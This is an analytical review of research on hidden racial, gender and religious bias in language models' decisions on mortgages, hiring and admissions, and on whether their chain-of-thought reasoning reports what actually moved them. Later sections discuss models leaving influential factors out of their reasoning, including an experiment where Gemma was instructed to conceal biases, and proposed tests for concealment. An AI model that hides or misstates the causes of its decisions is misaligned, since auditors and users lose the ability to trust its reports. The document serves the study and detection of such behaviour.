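Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied models whose decisions show no racial gap. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details, one with a white-sounding name and the other with a Black-sounding name. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.3 percent of the white-named applications and 27.1 percent of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

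The average difference in the model's activations between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8. Much of this growth seems to reflect overall growth in the activations, because the difference was only about 1 percent of their size both midway through the model and near its end.

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model by multiplying this difference by up to 40 and adding it to the activations. They pushed 32 white-named applications that the model had approved toward the Black average. When they did this in the middle layers at the strongest setting, the model denied almost all of them. Pushing Black-named applications toward the white average had little effect and did not turn denials into approvals.

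The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering mainly changed decisions about Black-named applications. If the asymmetry came from a stereotype about creditworthiness that models learn from similar text, it would probably have the same direction in Gemma and Qwen. The reversal suggests that the asymmetry depends more on how each model happens to process the signal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B made its output incoherent, and the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers.

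As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences from these pairs changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original difference carried information about race and not just about particular names. But they were also much shorter, and the steering formula multiplies each difference by the same factors, so the steering was weaker. A random direction with the same length as the racial one would be a stricter control.

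### Pushing a model outside its normal range

If the natural difference is about 1 percent of an activation's size, multiplying it by 40 gives a push of about 40 percent of that size. In the earlier example, where white names average 3 and Black names 5, this would move an application from 3 to 83, which is further than any change of name would move it.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common ways of editing activations produce states outside a model's natural range. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models, draws the practical conclusion that some large effects are spurious, because the edit activates circuits that the model never reaches in normal use. The software measures how unusual an edited activation *a* is by

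$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

where μ is the average of normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single number, *D* is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. The software flags anything above 2.

Removal can have the same problem. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the race and gender signals to zero instead of the midpoint, and Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value the models normally produce, as it is in the example. The midpoint is safer, although editing every layer at once could still create unusual combinations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along the curved region where natural activations lie instead of in a straight line.

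Changing the name on an application is a simpler way to estimate how a racial signal of ordinary strength affects the mortgage model. Doing so changed only 22 of 1,500 decisions, with nearly equal numbers in each direction. The steering results show that a strong racial signal can change Gemma's decisions, which matters if someone might tamper with the model, but they are not evidence that a hidden racial bias affects its ordinary decisions.

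### A direction for expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a representation closer to an opinion about a person. They compared activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for statements by novices. They then used the resulting "expertise" direction to steer three models screening IT résumés.

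| Model | Steered toward expertise | Not steered | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% hired | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Steering changed hiring rates in all three models, and most of them changed substantially when it pushed away from expertise. But without steering, the candidates that Llama-3-8B rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted. The expertise direction could change this model's decisions, but it does not seem to be what normally separates accepted candidates from rejected ones. Fuentes and Mueller found that Llama relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

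The researchers found no significant differences in hiring rates between racial or gender groups. In a separate experiment, users who asked professional questions received different expertise scores when they mentioned their own background. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income, which doesn't match the usual stereotypes. However, the evidence on race and gender is unclear because the paper describes such differences in its text but calls them not significant in a caption.

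### Whether a race direction is a belief about race

The race direction that Karvonen and Marks edited has some of the features that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief-like representation, since it works across different cues and affects the output. But it would support only the belief that "this applicant is Black", which is true and involves no opinion of Black people as a group.

Removing the direction for race can't show whether the model also has a general opinion of Black applicants. In Johnson's example, Mr. T and the program Hal both start from the information that Mary is a woman, but only Mr. T has a stored stereotype about women. Without that information, both would stop treating her differently because of her gender. In the same way, removing race would close a hiring gap whether the model has a general opinion of Black applicants or just a learned step from "Black" to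 "yes".

The expertise direction offers a better test, because it represents something an employer could treat as a reason to hire. An experimenter could take a task with a real gap, like Karvonen and Marks's, and run each résumé under a Black name while holding its expertise score at the value it has under a white name. If the gap closed, the name would be affecting the decision through the model's estimate of the applicant's competence, which is how a belief about the group's competence would affect it. If the gap remained, the name must be affecting the decision in another way, perhaps directly or through a different trait.

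## Whether people and models can report what moved them

Asking a model why it rejected an applicant is easier than editing its activations. Recruiters usually give an answer when asked the same question, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they decide. Randomised experiments can show whether these accounts leave out something that affected the decision.

### Mistaken accounts of one's own choices

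Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

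People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another of these studies, students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

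Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own reactions by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause them, and that an outsider could apply the same theory equally well. The explanation is right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A recruiter who relied on such a theory would cite an applicant's thin experience and not mention the applicant's name, whether or not the name had affected the decision.

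Some of the shoppers may have known about the effect of position and denied it to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. It is also hard to tell which individual explanations are wrong. In a third study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered related questions, such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share who gave a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent on average. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But since 10 percent would have given the same answer without the word pairs, about half of these explanations could have been correct.

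*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the fabrics without knowing why the last pair seemed best. The objection fairly limits what the study shows about introspection, but an employer checking for bias needs to know the cause of a decision.

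### Criteria that shift to fit the candidate

People can also give a reason that did affect their decision, but that they adopted because it favoured a particular candidate. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people judged a man or a woman for the job of police chief. They rated whatever qualities the man had as more important for the job, but did not see him as having better qualities than a woman with the same description. When evaluators committed to criteria before learning the candidate's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the flexible criteria helped produce the decision and were not just an excuse added afterwards.

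A later, larger replication did not find the original pattern. Male evaluators favoured the woman, female evaluators had no consistent preference, and the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Attitudes may have changed between the studies, and some participants may have guessed the study's purpose, since those who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women.

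The replication did not retest the effect of committing to criteria, but a 2019 experiment by Ebersole supports it in another setting. People who read research on day care and home care preferred whichever research method supported their existing beliefs, unless they had first stated which method they considered more valid. People therefore seem to shift their standards, but the evidence that this causes discrimination against women in hiring is now weak.

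### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

People seem to know more about their implicit attitudes than Nisbett and Wilson's results might suggest. Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) asked participants to predict their scores on five IATs before taking them. Three compared white people with Black, Asian or Latino people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. According to *Awareness and Calibration*, the median correlation between a person's predictions and scores was 0.65.

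In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn pooled 17 exact replications. They found accurate predictions in all of them, although Hahn had run or closely supervised every one. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other implicit tests and prediction tasks.

The correlation measures whether people can predict which tests they will score higher on, not how accurately they predict each score. Someone who predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and then scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has a perfect correlation despite underestimating every score.

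People could also make accurate predictions from general knowledge, by knowing how most people score and predicting the same for themselves. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* points out that earlier tests all used groups that participants already knew a lot about. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) used five IATs on gender stereotypes to compare general knowledge with self-knowledge. General knowledge accounted for part of the accuracy, but people's own predictions matched their scores better than the predictions of random other participants or the typical pattern did. This is good evidence that people know something about their own attitudes in particular.

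The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people infer their implicit attitudes from their own behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's, rather than knowing them directly by introspection. *A patchier picture still* replies that nobody can observe a test performance that has not happened yet. But people may remember how they reacted to similar faces or names before, so their success in predicting their test results does not rule out Holroyd's view.

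Hahn's results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's because people can be aware of an attitude without being aware of its source or its effect. A recruiter may know that Black-sounding names make her slightly uneasy, but not where the unease came from or whether it led her to reject a particular résumé. Hahn's prediction studies test awareness of the attitude, while Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study tests awareness of an effect.

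Becoming aware of an implicit bias can make people more willing to admit that they are biased. *Facing one's implicit biases* reports six studies by Hahn and Gawronski in which people who predicted their reactions to pictures of minority groups showed more explicit bias or more readily acknowledged being racially biased. But admitting bias doesn't tell a recruiter which of her decisions it affected.

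### Factors missing from a model's reasoning

With a language model, researchers can collect matched decisions and the reasoning behind each one. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change decisions but are missing from the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might matter, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions.
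2. For each factor, a model rewrites applications in two versions, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. Another model discards factors whose rewrites also change something else.
3. The tested model reasons about both versions and decides. McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold because there are many factors, shows whether the discordant pairs lean one way.
4. Another model checks whether the reasoning in the discordant pairs cites the factor as a consideration. Dismissing it as "not a factor" also counts.

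The method drops a factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of discordant pairs. It reports any other factor with a significant effect as an "unverbalized bias", so the reasoning may still occasionally mention a factor with that label.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives the largest unverbalized effect of each kind in percentage points. All of them favoured women or minority applicants. A dash means the method reported no unverbalized effect, because the model cited the factor too often, the method found no effect, or the method did not test for one.

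| Model | Hiring: gender | Hiring: race | Loans: gender | Loans: race or religion | University: gender | University: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | – | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.8 | – | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 | – | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 3.1 | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.0 | – |
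| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 | – | 6.0 | – | 4.6 |

The method also found effects that researchers had not thought to test. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

#### The effect of religion on loans

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority ones. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version but judged that good credit outweighed them in the other. This resembles the shifting criteria that Uhlmann and Cohen described, except that here the model weighed the same fact differently in two versions of a single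 application.

The 12.4 percent figure probably makes the reasoning look less complete than it was, because some of the decisions would have changed anyway. If *b* pairs favoured the minority religion and *c* the majority one, the reported gap and p-value imply roughly

$$b-c \approx 0.037 \times 2500 \approx 92, \qquad b+c \approx \frac{92^2}{24} \approx 350$$

where 24 is the value of McNemar's statistic that corresponds to the p-value. About 220 pairs therefore favoured the minority religion and 130 the majority one. If chance changed decisions equally often in both directions, religion would account for only about 92 of the 350, or roughly a quarter. Fully accurate reasoning might then have cited religion in about a quarter of the cases, not all of them. Religion could also have had real effects in both directions, which would raise that share. Running each version several times would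 help to separate these effects from chance, but Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer per version.

#### How often models cite the factors

Models cited many of the factors the method proposed. In hiring, for example, they discussed international experience and how far away an applicant lived, both of which had significant effects. In the loan task, the method discarded 97 percent of the factors proposed for QwQ because its reasoning cited them too often. The paper also reports that models cited the factor in 83 percent of the table entries without an unverbalized effect. The table shows this in only 40 of those 131 entries, or 31 percent, so the higher figure seems to be a mistake.

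Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a detail is not always the same as accurately reporting its influence. In loan decisions, Grok called such details "irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the method counted this as a mention. If the details affected the decision anyway, the stated reasoning was wrong about what caused it, much as the shoppers were wrong when they denied that position mattered.

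### What reasoning does to measured bias

Reasoning can also change the bias itself. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones gave models the word-association test with and without reasoning. They tested fifteen stereotypes, ran each test 50 times and averaged the scores. A score of zero means no stereotype.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
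|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Overall | 0.488 | 0.299 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be responsible for the whole difference. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because only the model's "thinking" setting changed. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

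Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general, using words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover race and gender but not the word "restore". That is plausible, but the comparison relies on a single set of non-social words, and reasoning also did not significantly change five of the fifteen stereotypes.

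Step-by-step reasoning helped less consistently on questions about gender. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five open models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct response was always some version of "cannot be determined". On one set of questions, reasoning step by step raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers from 43 to 76 percent. On another, it lowered QwQ's from 85 to 68 percent. On a third, it did not change how often QwQ was right, but it doubled the model's preference for stereotypical answers over anti-stereotypical ones.

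Pearman and colleagues also looked inside three of the models. Reasoning made attention more balanced between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words, but a small classifier could usually still predict from the activations which kind of answer the model would choose. They conclude that gender bias remains in the model and that reasoning changes it only superficially. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because activations that lead to an answer should contain information about it even in an unbiased model.

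The analysis of the reasoning texts is more informative. Logically coherent reasoning was about equally common before biased and unbiased answers, and some biased answers contradicted the reasoning before them. An auditor who reads only the reasoning could therefore miss the bias.

### Why a factor might go unmentioned

If an applicant's religion changes a model's loan decision and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, the model may be concealing the influence. To do so, it would have to represent religion as affecting its decision and leave that out of the text. Religion may instead affect the decision through processing that the model cannot report. The model might also reach its decision first and then compose reasoning to fit it. These explanations can overlap, since a model could decide early because of a factor it cannot report.

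Models can leave a factor out of their explanations when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain factors, and either to hide this or to state it openly. Their method detected 85 percent of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. But it cannot distinguish a bias that a model conceals from one that it cannot report. In the main experiment, nobody told the models to hide anything, and the Gemma models also failed to mention formal tone, which they would have little reason to conceal. For that factor, at least, it seems more likely that the models could not report the bias than that they hid it.

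To test for concealment, an experimenter could tell the model that the bank allows it to consider religion, or that nobody will read its reasoning. A model that had been concealing religion's influence should then mention religion more often. But permission might also make religion seem a more plausible reason to give, so the experimenter should give the same permission for a factthat has no effect on the model's decisions. If the model starts citing that factor too, it is probably giving reasons because they seem plausible, like the readers who overrated the effect of the crib's description.

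An experimenter could test a model's access to the causes of its decisions by following the design that Rahmani Azad and colleagues used with people. The experimenter would ask the model whether its decision would change if the applicant had a different religion, then ask other models the same question about it. If the model predicts its own decisions better than the others do, it has some information about itself that its reasoning leaves out. If it does no better, it may just be applying general knowledge about how models behave.

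An experimenter could test whether the decision comes before the reasoning by swapping the reasoning texts between the two versions of an application and asking for a decision again. If the decision changes with the text, the reasoning contributes to it, and religion may affect the decision by changing how the model weighs the debts. If the decision still depends on the stated religion, the reasoning matters less. The experimenter could also check whether the activations predict the decision before the reasoning begins. Pearman and colleagues took their activations from the reasoning, so their results do not show whether the decision came first.

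Claude's association scores dropped when it reasoned, which is evidence that its reasoning is not always written to fit an earlier decision. If Claude had already settled on the pairings it gives without reasoning, its scores should have stayed about the same. The unchanged scores for Gemini and Llama are more consistent with reasoning written to fit an earlier decision, but their reasoning could also have affected the answer without opposing the stereotype.

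### Deliberation, beliefs and associations

A bias that shrinks with reasoning could be a belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to reasons, but it could also be an association. If it is an association, reasoning overrides the link between a group and a stereotype. If it is a belief, reasoning brings in other beliefs that outweigh it, such as that race has nothing to do with guilt. Claude has the same weights whether thinking is on or off, so its reasoning cannot have permanently revised a stored belief. In either case, the bias should return when the reasoning is switched off.

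A better test would vary the content of the reasoning. An experimenter could compare a strong argument with a weak one, as Briñol and colleagues did with people, but write both in nearly the same words. If both reduce the bias equally, the model is more likely to be overriding an association. If the bias is a rule that the model follows without representing it, as in Johnson's examples, the model may have no stored claim that an argument could contradict or that the model could report.

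Deliberation can also contribute to bias by supplying reasons for a decision that the group marker has already influenced. An employer could guard against this by having a model set its criteria and their weights before it sees any applications, as Uhlmann and Cohen did with people. If the gap between groups then closed, it had probably depended on the model's freedom to weigh the same facts differently for different applicants. If the gap remained even though the model scored the facts consistently, that would suggest the marker affects the final answer more directly.
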